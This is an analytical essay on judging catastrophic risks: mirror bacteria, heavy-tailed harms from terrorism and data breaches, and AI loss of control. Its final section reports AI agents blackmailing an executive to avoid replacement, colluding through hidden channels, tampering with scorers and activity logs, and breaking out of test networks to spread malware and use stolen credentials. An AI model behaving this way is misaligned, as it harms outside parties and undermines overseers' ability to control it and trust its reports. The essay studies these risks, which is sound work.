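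Adamala and colleagues write that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. If they had written only that, one could say the same of the glue. But they also describe each step of the catastrophe in enough detail that other scientists have been able to challenge their account.

### Whether immune systems would notice

The body's first defences recognise bacteria by characteristic molecules on their surfaces. *Microbial Primer*, a 2026 introduction to the subject, notes that virtually all of these molecules are chiral, so their mirror versions would probably not trigger these defences. A few defences work regardless of handedness, but it is unclear what would activate them. The slower defences that produce antibodies are more flexible, but they usually depend on cutting foreign proteins into pieces and displaying the pieces to other immune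 cells. Experiments have found that mirror proteins resist cutting.

Some natural bacteria contain mirror-image amino acids. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* gives the example of the anthrax bacterium, whose capsule is made of them. A vaccine based on the capsule material produced antibodies that helped immune cells to swallow the bacteria. Mammals therefore have some defence against mirror bacteria, but this kind of response works without the help of T cells, and an animal that relied on it alone would be poorly protected.

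In *AAI Members Among Those Calling for a Stop to Mirror Life Research* (2025), the American Association of Immunologists reports a broader complaint from an immunologist named Perrin, who thought the *Science* article overstated the danger. Perrin said it paid too little attention to the immune system's capacity to respond, how complicated it is for a microbe to cause disease, and the many drugs available. The point about drugs now looks weaker. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* (2026) found that existing antibiotics would bind less well to the mirror versions of the molecules they attack, though nobody has tested them on the real mirror molecules inside a cell. Even if the drugs worked in patients, they could not be used to treat a forest.

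### Competing for food

Mirror bacteria would also need nutrients they could use. Some nutrients, such as carbon dioxide and fatty acids, have no handedness, and *E. coli* grows well on nutrients of this kind in the laboratory. But most food in a living ecosystem has the wrong handedness for a mirror organism. The biochemist Andrew Ellington said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage". Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues modelled the competition in *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026) and concluded that mirror organisms are highly unlikely to establish themselves widely.

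One of their models shows what the answer depends on. Dead cells release nutrients, of which a share λ has no handedness and the rest has the natural one. Mirror cells use the natural-handed food with an efficiency e, where 1 would mean as well as the natives do. If the two kinds are otherwise alike, a few mirror cells can invade when

mirror death rate / natural death rate < λ + e(1 − λ)

| Share of nutrients without handedness (λ) | Efficiency on natural-handed food (e) | Mirror cells invade if their death rate is below |
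|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10% of the natural rate |
| 10% | 0.5 | 55% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 75% |

Unless mirror cells can use all the available food as well as natural bacteria do, the right-hand side is below 1, so they always lose if both kinds die at the same rate. In *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”* (July 2026), Agashe, Binder and colleagues point out that many of the models in the original paper's main text assume equal death rates. In surface waters, fertile soils and animal tissues, they write, bacteria die mostly from viruses, predators, rival microbes and immune attack, which mirror bacteria would largely escape. When Pla-Mauri and colleagues include such deaths, their models allow an invasion. They also find that an antibiotic with some effect on mirror cells could still help those cells by removing their natural competitors.

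Agashe and colleagues make the stronger argument here. The models support "highly unlikely" only where handedness makes little difference to what kills bacteria, and it probably makes a large difference in many of the places people care about. Someone could also raise e deliberately. A natural bacterium already digests left-handed glucose, and mirror images of its enzymes would let a mirror bacterium digest ordinary glucose. None of this shows that an invasion is likely, because nobody has measured how fast a mirror cell would die. *Mirror Organisms Are Not Immune to Predation* argues that predators could still eat mirror cells, and Adamala and colleagues are less sure about predators than about viruses. If predators could digest even part of a mirror cell, they would keep hunting mirror cells, and the ratio in the formula would rise.

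### Whether anyone could build one

Evolution could not produce mirror bacteria from existing life, because it would have to reverse almost every molecule at once, but laboratories might be able to build them. Chemists can already make large working mirror proteins and mirror strands of DNA and RNA thousands of units long. But nobody has built even an ordinary bacterium from non-living parts. Speakers at a September 2025 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), called both an artificial cell and a synthetic ribosome (the machine that makes a cell's proteins) major technical challenges.

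The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate that creating mirror bacteria would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research institute RAND in November, gives the same range of years. Some scientists doubt that such a distant possibility warrants alarm now. But the distance also makes restraint easier because, unlike with CFCs, nobody has to give up a working product or dismantle an industry.

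### Testing without the organism

Israel's group could directly test the kind of bacterium people feared. They made one carrying a complete tumour virus, using a mouse virus in place of a human one, and the worst likely outcome was some infected mice in a sealed laboratory. For an equivalent test of mirror bacteria, someone would have to make them and then put them into an animal or a tray of soil.

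Adamala and colleagues do not think any containment would be good enough. A designer could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient not found in nature, but the bacteria might evolve a way around this, and accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories. Even a strain that never escaped would show others that mirror bacteria can be made and how to make them, and a skilled team could remove the safeguards fairly easily. There would also be no good remedy. The *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, the nearly 300-page analysis behind the article, considers releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria. In a passage Hanks quotes in The Debrief, it says the viruses might shrink the bacterial population but would have little realistic prospect of averting the damage.

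Physicists who worried about colliders could look at the Moon and old stars, which have survived similar collisions with cosmic rays. Biologists have no comparable record for mirror bacteria. Pla-Mauri and colleagues take the absence of mirror life on Earth as a sign that it could not survive, but Agashe and colleagues answer that it more probably never arose.

Researchers can still test much of the proposed path safely. They can expose immune cells, miniature organs or animals to mirror proteins and sugars, which cannot reproduce. In *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, calls this the next big thing to check and says it should not be hard with a laboratory and some funding. If mirror components provoked a strong immune response, most of the reason to fear universal infection would be gone.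 If they provoked none, the case against ever building the organism would be much stronger, and the tests would not have brought anyone closer to building it. Some uncertainty would remain either way, because such tests cannot show how a living population would fare in soil or seawater.

### The response up to 2026

Adamala and colleagues propose restrictions that would apply well before anyone made a living mirror cell. They would bar research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, as well as the production of a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They want no new limits on individual mirror molecules, which last longer in the body than natural ones and might make good drugs, and they would let most work on synthetic cells of natural handedness continue. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, some signatories describe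 themselves as passionate defenders of free research who are making an exception.

Several American funders have since said that they will not pay for work aimed at mirror life. Participants at a 2025 conference marking the anniversary of Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create it unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. In February 2026 Ireland found no sign of a moratorium, which disappointed Fady, who thought a rule against aiming directly at mirror life was a simple thing to ask. In March, according to Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life is growing. Others have begun to prepare in case prevention fails. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror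 life’ bio-hazards*, from October, proposes detecting mirror organisms by the light their molecules give off.

The hardest argument is about the mirror ribosome, which could make mirror drugs cheaply in a test tube but would also be a big step towards a mirror cell. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Ellington doubts that mirror bacteria could compete, but he suggested at the National Academies workshop that the ribosome might be a red line. Another speaker, Romy Chakraborty, thought it too early to choose safeguards. James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that supports discussion of the risks, wanted clear technical milestones at which work would pause while people weighed the evidence.

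### What a pause buys and what it costs

The unknown-tail argument seems to rule out every invention partly because people take "precaution" to mean a ban. Asilomar shows that it can mean something milder. A pause of about seven months was followed by rules that were strict for a few experiments and light for many, and the rules were loosened as results came in. Under similarly graded rules, the glue would go through ordinary product tests and then be sold.

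Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on what it would reveal and how long it would last. Suppose a technology would bring a benefit of 1 unit a year for 50 years, but has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Permitting it now is worth 50 − 10 = 40 units on average, and a permanent ban is worth nothing. If a two-year pause would reveal for certain whether the danger is real, society would have a 99 percent chance of collecting the remaining 48 units. That is worth about 47.5 units on average, more than either alternative. But if society would learn nothing in those two years, the pause only delays the technology and loses 2 units of benefit. Even with a perfect test at the end, a pause of more than about nine and a half years would be worse than immediate permission.

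If the possible loss were 100,000, permission would be worth −950, and waiting would make sense for as long as the question stayed open. Adamala and colleagues see mirror bacteria in roughly this way. They expect few benefits that chemists could not get in other ways, and they propose a restriction with no end date, though compelling evidence of safety might lift it. Getting decisive evidence may require making the organism, so the pause could be permanent. The calculation also requires a probability, and choosing a level of containment requires at least a rough one. NIH's first rules were stricter for DNA from species more closely related to humans. This was an educated guess, and later experience suggested that most of the strictness had been unnecessary.

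Critics think such guesses do great harm. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, came to see the moratorium as a mistake. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, which wanted to clone the human insulin gene, had to take its work to a maximum-containment laboratory in England, where the experiment failed. A rival team from Genentech and the City of Hope research centre faced lighter rules because it used synthetic DNA, and it succeeded that year. Bacterial insulin reached patients in 1982, so the rules delayed some researchers without stopping the technology. But many people could die if a drug with no substitute were delayed in the same way.

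People who work on mirror molecules have the same worry. Fady reports concern in biomedicine and biotechnology that restrictions will stifle important innovation. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium at which Aoki, a Japanese researcher, argued that synthesising mirror life would greatly speed up work on new drugs, antibodies that the body does not break down, and materials such as mirror silk. Aoki also presented estimates of what these would be worth. Adamala and colleagues would leave most of those products legal and rule out only the fastest way of making them. How much benefit would be lost depends largely on whether the restrictions also cover mirror ribosomes.

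## Terrorist attacks, data breaches and harm chosen by an adversary

The disasters that people feared from colliders, refrigerants and modified crops would have been accidents, whereas terrorists and thieves look for the place where an attack will achieve the most. Harm may become heavy-tailed whenever someone looks for ways to cause it. If so, any technology that a hostile person could misuse, including a kitchen knife, would pass the heavy-tail test for that reason alone. Records of terrorist attacks and data breaches are large enough to check this idea.

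### What counts as evidence of a heavy tail

If both axes of a graph are logarithmic, a power law makes a straight line. Researchers have often treated a roughly straight line as proof of a power law, but other distributions also look nearly straight over a limited range. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, recommend a stricter procedure:

1. Estimate the size m above which the power law starts, and then the tail index. With n observations x above m, the index is n divided by the sum of ln(x/m).
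2. Measure the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve. Then draw a few thousand artificial data sets from the curve and measure the same gap for each. If no more than 10 percent of them fit as badly as the real data, reject the power law.
3. Compare how probable the data are under the power law and under rivals such as the exponential and the log-normal, a distribution in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve.

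"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" tested 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws, and 17 passed its goodness-of-fit test. Only the frequency of words in *Moby-Dick* made a truly convincing case for a power law, because in the other data sets a different distribution usually fitted about as well. With 100 observations or fewer, the goodness-of-fit test often cannot reject a power law even when the data come from an exponential distribution.

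In 2012 Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter wrote in *Science* that the "overwhelming majority" of reported power laws had failed statistical testing. Overcoming Bias' *Rah Power Laws* quotes this and contrasts it with the study they cited, discussed above. Their claim is close to right if only the one convincing case out of 24 counts as a success, but not if all 17 that passed do.

The heavy-tail test does not require a power law, however. The log-normal is heavy-tailed too, and Clauset, Shalizi and Newman ruled out the thin-tailed exponential for 21 of the 24 data sets. The choice between heavy-tailed distributions matters when someone extrapolates to events larger than any on record. For example, a power law can have an infinite mean, unlike a log-normal. According to Three-Toed Sloth (2012), disaster scenarios for solar flares depend on a pure power law in the tail, which has little support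 in the data.

A good fit to a power law also does not show what process produced the data. Many different processes lead to the same power law, and mixing unrelated heavy-tailed quantities can produce one too. Anyone who extrapolates beyond the data therefore also needs evidence of a generating process that explains why the pattern should continue.

### Deaths in terrorist attacks

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied a database of attacks worldwide from 1968 to June 2006. Of these attacks, 9,101 killed at least one person. Those killed about 4 people on average, and the deadliest, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749. For attacks that killed 12 or more, they estimated a power law with a tail index of 1.38, which implies a finite mean but an infinite variance. Their figure appears as 2.38 because papers in this field usually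 give the exponent of the probability density, which is one larger. They rejected the log-normal, but Clauset, Shalizi and Newman compared it directly with the power law on the same data and could not choose between them, although they ruled out the exponential.

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) tested whether the September 11 attack in New York was a statistical outlier. They removed it from a record of 13,274 deadly attacks, in which the next largest killed about 500 people, and fitted a tail to the rest. They then calculated the chance of at least one attack as deadly in 40 years, and repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data. The estimated chance was 30 to 35 percent with a power law, 19 percent with a stretched exponential (a heavy-tailed distribution that is thinner than a power law) and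 11 percent with a log-normal. The attack was therefore not an outlier under any of these tails.

Clauset and Woodard also put the chance of another attack on that scale between 2012 and 2021 at 19 to 46 percent, assuming about 2,000 deadly attacks a year. The estimate treats attacks as independent draws from an unchanging distribution. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that other statisticians questioned this assumption. Clauset and Woodard agree that it cannot hold indefinitely, and add that their figures take past prevention efforts as given.

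Getting from such attacks to ruin takes a much longer extrapolation. About 8 percent of deadly attacks kill at least ten people. With a tail index of 1.4 and 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the power law implies an attack that kills a million people about once in 60,000 years, and one that kills eight billion about once in 18 billion years. Neither estimate is reliable, because attacks on that scale would need different weapons from those used in recorded attacks. But the calculation shows that a heavy tail does not by itself make ruin likely.

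Clauset, Young and Gleditsch also fitted a separate power law for each type of weapon, counting the injured as well as the dead.

| Weapon | Attacks | Tail index | Most casualties in one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives | 254 | 1.6 | 107 |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 1.5 | 5,213 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 1.4 | 1,058 |
| Fire | 133 | 0.9 | 1,200 |
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 0.5 | 5,012 |

The last row rests on very few attacks, and the researchers think its largest figure, for the sarin attack in Tokyo, is too high. Knives, in the first row, have nearly the same tail index as explosives, although the worst knife attack hurt about a fiftieth as many people as the worst explosives attack. The knife fit is weak because only 52 attacks were large enough to include, but if it is right, knives pass the heavy-tail test. The index does not show how large the harms can get, so a test meant to pick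 out threats of ruin must also account for how far the tail could extend.

### Records lost in data breaches

Maillart and Sornette's *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2008) examined 956 incidents, mostly in the United States, in which organisations lost personal records. Above about 70,000 records, the sizes followed a power law with an index of 0.7, give or take 0.1. The mean is therefore infinite, and twice as many breaches would typically expose about 2.7 times as many records.

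Maillart and Sornette compared the power law with a stretched exponential. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, tested more than 20 distributions on 2,253 later American breaches and rejected all but the log-normal. They used breaches of every size, whereas Maillart and Sornette fitted only the tail. Edwards and his colleagues regard the earlier power law as indistinguishable from the tail of their log-normal.

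Their estimates for malicious breaches show why. The table gives how many times rarer breaches become with each tenfold increase in size.

| Increase in records lost | Power law, index 0.7 | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 1 million | 5 | 3.7 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 5 | 5.7 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 5 | 8.9 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 5 | 14 |

The two distributions are very similar over the range with plenty of data. They diverge above 10 million records, where there are few breaches to compare them with. The log-normal has a finite mean of about 680,000 records, though that is more than 200 times its median. Even that mean may understate the danger, because the largest breaches, as Edwards and colleagues acknowledge, depart from the fitted curve.

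The financial losses are even less certain. Edwards and colleagues projected the cost of American data breaches over the three years from September 2015. At a flat $201 per record, the total came to between $9 billion and $179 billion. A second model, in which the cost of a breach grows as the 0.76th power of the number of records, gave $4 billion to $20 billion. Under that model, a tail index of 0.7 for records becomes about 0.9 for dollars. Given the error in the 0.7 estimate, the mean cost could be finite or infinite.

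Edwards and colleagues also separated the 781 breaches by attackers from the 1,412 accidental ones, such as a lost laptop or a file posted in the wrong place. The typical malicious breach was about eight times as large as the typical accidental one, but both kinds were heavy-tailed. The accidents fitted a version of the log-normal distribution that allows extra skew towards large losses. Since no adversary chose the accidents, adversaries searching for targets cannot be the only cause of the heavy tail.

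Maillart and Sornette trace the power law in breach sizes to the sizes of organisations. Company sizes follow a power law with an index of about 1, and the largest breaches grow roughly as an organisation's size raised to the power 1.3. Together these imply an index of 1/1.3, or about 0.77, for breach sizes, which is close to what they measured.

### The best of a million targets

An attacker who can search for targets can exploit even a thin tail. Suppose he can examine a million targets and choose the one where he would do the most harm. If harm follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the harm at that target is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above the average, or about 173.

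If harm follows a power law with tail index a, the chance that a single draw exceeds x times the minimum is x^(−a). The best of n draws is roughly where this chance equals 1/n, which gives

best of n ≈ n^(1/a) times the minimum

| Targets examined | Bell curve: standard deviations above average | Power law, a = 1.5: multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 464 |
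| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 10,000 |

An attacker who chose at random from the power law would average only 3 times the minimum. Searching helps him so much because some targets were already thousands of times as vulnerable as the rest. Far out in the tail, the chance that the best of n draws exceeds x is about n × x^(−a), so searching makes extreme harm about n times as likely without changing the index a, which determines how fat the tail is. If the distribution across targets is thin-tailed, the distribution of search results is too. The same arithmetic applies to any searcher, including a program that exploits an error in an AI system's training objective.

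Real attackers are far worse at finding the most damaging target than an ideal attacker would be. The largest targets are often the best guarded, and an attacker may misjudge how much harm he would do. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch found that the number of deaths in an attack correlated only weakly (about 0.2) with the population of the city where it happened. City populations are heavy-tailed, but this does not seem to explain the heavy tail in terrorism deaths in the way that company sizes explain the heavy tail in data breaches.

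An adversary's search can create a heavy tail if its results compound. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch propose a toy model in which an attack becomes deadlier the longer terrorists plan it, but the state also has more time to stop it. Suppose that each month the potential death toll doubles and the state foils half of the remaining plots. A plot needs ten months to grow a thousandfold, and about one in a thousand survives that long. Death tolls then follow a power law with an index of 1, even though planning times are thin-tailed. If the state foiled three-quarters of the plots each month, the index would be 2, and only about one plot in a million would grow a thousandfold.

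The fat tail depends on the doubling, because the tail would be thin if each month of planning added the same number of deaths. The researchers offer examples, such as the years of planning behind the 2001 attacks and the hurried London bombings of 21 July 2005, which failed. But they did not measure whether the effect of planning compounds, and the model's roughly correct exponent is weak evidence that it does, since many other processes can produce the same exponent.

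### Heavy tails from good design

Defenders can also produce a heavy tail of losses when they economise sensibly. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle argue that systems which engineers or natural selection have tuned to withstand expected hazards tend to have power-law losses and to be extremely sensitive to unexpected hazards. *Re-inventing Willis* describes their standard example, a forest where lightning strikes some regions more often than others and where the fire roads that stop a blaze from spreading cost money to maintain.

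Suppose a forest has 20 regions, each half as likely to catch fire as the one before, and the area a fire burns is inversely proportional to the spending on roads in its region. To minimise the average loss, a planner will spend in proportion to the square root of each region's chance of fire. A region where fire is four times rarer then gets half the money, and its fires are twice as large. Across the forest, the chance of a fire larger than x falls as x^(−2), a power law with an index of 2. The planner's trade-off therefore produces heavy-tailed losses even though the chances of fire are thin-tailed.

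*Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle derive a power law only by assuming others. The objection partly applies here too, since the assumption about spending and area is itself a power law. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) notes that different goals and constraints can produce other heavy-tailed distributions. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman rejected a pure power law for forest fires on American federal land and found that a version with a cut-off at large sizes fitted much better.

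Unlike lightning, an arsonist might use the road map to choose where to start a fire. In the example, the next lightning fire has about a one in a million chance of starting in the last region, where a fire would burn about 700 times the area of one in the first region. An arsonist can go there deliberately. So a system that engineers have optimised against accidents can be badly exposed to an adversary, even though he did not create its weak points.

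A planner who expects arson would instead spend the same amount in every region, which makes all fires the same size and removes the tail. The average loss from lightning becomes 3.4 times as large, but the worst possible fire shrinks to about 1/120 of its former size. The heaviness of the tail therefore depends on which threat the defenders have prepared for, and they can change those preparations.

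### Adaptation and the attacks of 2026

The older records suggest that defenders adapt. Edwards and colleagues found no upward trend in the size or frequency of breaches over ten years, despite regular reports of alarming increases. Those reports compare annual totals, which swing widely because a few huge breaches dominate them. In *Evidence Shows Data Breaches Not Increasing*, Schneier quotes a possible explanation, the Red Queen hypothesis from biology, which holds that competitors must keep adapting just to hold their position. Maillart and Sornette found the same distribution of losses in business, education, government and medicine, and suggest that organisations facing greater threats compensate with better security.

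AI could upset this balance by making it easier to search for targets. If harm has a tail index of 1.5, an attacker who can examine ten million targets instead of one million increases the harm from the worst one he finds by a factor of 4.6. If harm follows a bell curve, the worst one only rises from 4.9 to 5.3 standard deviations above the mean.

In early November 2026 Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that he attributed the danger to the scale at which attackers could now find old weaknesses, not to a new form of attack. Defenders were using AI on the same weaknesses. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Experts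 had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

Horne added that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. A surge like this can raise the danger even if attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws discovered. If that share stayed constant, doubling the number of flaws discovered would double the number exploited.

By 24 November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks that people carried out with AI. The AI systems were not acting against their operators' wishes. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the agency found nothing new in the weaknesses or the tools' capabilities, but thought AI was making attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper to run. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers, although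 it can still help them a great deal.

These figures all measure how often attacks happen or how many flaws exist, so they can't be used to tell whether the tail of harm has become fatter. But more frequent attacks make an extreme one more likely even if the tail stays the same. In Clauset and Woodard's forecast, five times as many terrorist attacks a year, with the same tail, would have raised the chance of another attack as large as the one in New York from 19–46 percent to 64–94 percent. AI would also fatten the tail only if it did more than multiply ordinary attacks, for example by helping attackers compound their gains faster than defenders can stop them.

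## Whether loss of control over AI has a specified mechanism

The attackers of autumn 2026 used AI as a tool, and it did what they asked. Writers who worry about loss of control fear instead that AI systems could pursue goals nobody intended, and that people could no longer stop or correct them. Some argue only that nobody can foresee what a machine much smarter than people would do. Others describe a causal path from the way companies train AI to a permanent loss of human power, as the mechanism test requires.

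### Unforeseeable moves and a foreseeable loss

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) begins *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* with the general worry. Humans decide the fate of chimpanzees, arguably because humans are more intelligent, so chimpanzees should have been careful about building humans if they had any choice. Carlsmith agrees that creating agents much more intelligent than people is "playing with fire", but finds the comparison far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. They also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will shape the machines they build.

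On its own, this worry is close to the unknown-tail argument. It is better supported than the worry about glue because it identifies a property that may have given one species power over others. But it gives no reason why a machine would use that property against people.

Yudkowsky often compares loss of control over AI to a chess game. An amateur who plays a strong chess program cannot predict its moves but can be confident of losing, so it is possible to know that a machine would win without knowing how. The comparison works because everyone knows the program aims to win. If nobody knows a machine's aims, its cleverness alone does not make a bad outcome likely. The argument from unpredictability therefore needs a separate reason to expect the machine's aims to conflict with ours.

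### From training to disempowerment

Carlsmith supplies that reason in six steps. The steps concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they represent the world well enough for those plans to account for what power would achieve. Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps hold. The last column gives the main support for each step as of late 2026.

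| Step | Probability (2021) | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | Observation |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Observation |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive | 40% | Observation and theory |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Theory, with small observed cases |
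| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | Theory, with large unknowns |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A judgement about value |

The probabilities multiply to about 5 percent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Someone who now treated the first two rows as certain and kept the other numbers would get 10 percent. If she also cut the chance of permanent disempowerment from 40 to 4 percent, she would get 1 percent.

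Unintended aims can arise because developers usually train a system on a proxy, such as a score or a human rating, that usually but not always matches what they want. One system that earned points for hitting green blocks during a boat race learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another, which people rated on whether it grasped an object, learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to grasp it. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when it is unintended but competent, like a missile chasing the wrong target rather than a power station melting down.

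Errors of this kind are easy to fix in weak systems. They become harder to anticipate as systems improve, because an advanced system is useful partly for finding solutions people would not think of. Some of the unpredictability therefore has a known cause, unlike our ignorance about what an arbitrary new product might do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the same mechanism in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They stress that companies grow modern AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, and nobody chooses or can reliably read the aims that result. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception. They think a superhuman system's preferences would almost certainly diverge from ours too, with fatal results. Carlsmith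 put the probability that such systems would be hard to avoid at 40 percent, so people who accept the mechanism can still disagree widely about how reliably it operates.

The step from unintended aims to power-seeking depends on an idea called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any objective, so a capable planner will tend to pursue them. In an OpenAI experiment, simulated players earned rewards only for hiding from or finding the other team, but they learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps.

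Carlsmith says that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim and could be false. He imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and wrongly favours one town, but never considers plans that would give it more power. Training might produce systems like this, since developers penalise any power-seeking they notice. Most people don't spend their lives pursuing power either. Carlsmith answers that this is because power is usually hard to get, and that most people would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. He still names this part of the argument as one of those where its abstractions are most likely to mislead.

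Power-seeking would also make the harm harder to repair. An AI system that gained from staying in operation might resist the people trying to stop it, whereas radioactive contamination is difficult to clean up but does not resist the cleanup. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, judged that existing systems could not yet escape human control in this way, though they were improving at relevant skills. It reported wide disagreement about whether later systems would.

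### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control gradually, without a hostile machine or a sudden breakthrough. Economies, governments and cultures have mostly served people because they could not function without people. A state that depends on taxing workers, for example, has a reason to educate them and to avoid provoking them. If AI does the work, that reason weakens. Companies and officials who keep humans in charge are outcompeted by those who do not, and wealth from automated firms buys political influence, which removes further protections. Eventually people might have too little influence to reverse the process.

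*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws one version of this path as a flowchart in which AI becomes capable and spreads, people lose economically viable jobs, and then they cannot afford what they need to survive. Safer training would not be enough to prevent this, because every system along the path could be doing exactly what its owner asked. Much of the remedy would have to come after deployment, through how societies integrate AI and provide for people.

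The spread of AI at work can be observed, and economists have long studied how institutions respond to those whose labour or taxes they need. The claim that the loss of control would become permanent is much more speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption needs an argument, because people who have lost their jobs can still vote for some time, and a collapse in their spending could cut off the money that pays for AI. These accounts therefore lead to catastrophe only if automated firms can thrive without human customers, or if political resistance comes too late.

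### Break-ins during tests

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divided Carlsmith's premises into narrower claims that could be checked separately, such as whether AI systems will know if they are in training or in use. It found strong evidence that AI systems pursue unintended objectives, but no public example of one seeking power against its designers' wishes. Researchers have since found cases that come much closer to this kind of power-seeking.

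In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI systems working for a fictional company discovered that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many of them threatened to reveal the affair, including Claude Opus 4 in 96 percent of runs of one version. The experimenters had built a situation with few other options. In a related test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 7 percent of those where it said the situation was a test.

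Further evidence came from an unplanned incident in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking exercises, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and found a channel for leaving each other messages. In about five days, some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

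About 700 of them joined the attack, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was out of bounds and unethical. They mainly sought information about the program that would score them, so that they could trick it into passing them. At least 20 percent of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsifications. The stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, not people.

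The agents gained access, information and influence over one another as means to an end, as instrumental convergence predicts. They showed less sign of self-preservation. Some ran experiments to get information for the others, even though doing so would probably ruin their own attempt. This is compatible with the theory, because an agent can advance an objective by helping others that share it, but it does not fit a simple picture of machines that protect themselves first.

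In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. Each was told there was no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of those machines to enter a security company's live database. Along the way, it searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account.

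In its reasoning, Mythos 5 generally described the internet as a simulation. To test whether the evidence justified this, Anthropic showed the same outputs one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which classed 79 percent of them as likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly classed about 1 percent of them that way. The researchers then reran the model many times from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it noted that the target might be real rose from 11 to 88 percent, but it still went out of bounds in roughly 45 percent of runs, about as often as before. Telling the model outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped the upload by that route.

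Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and assumed that it had permission. An internal research model stopped when it recognised a company's name, but it stopped in only 5.5 percent of reruns from that point. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried eight times to abandon it, but the command to stop did not work.

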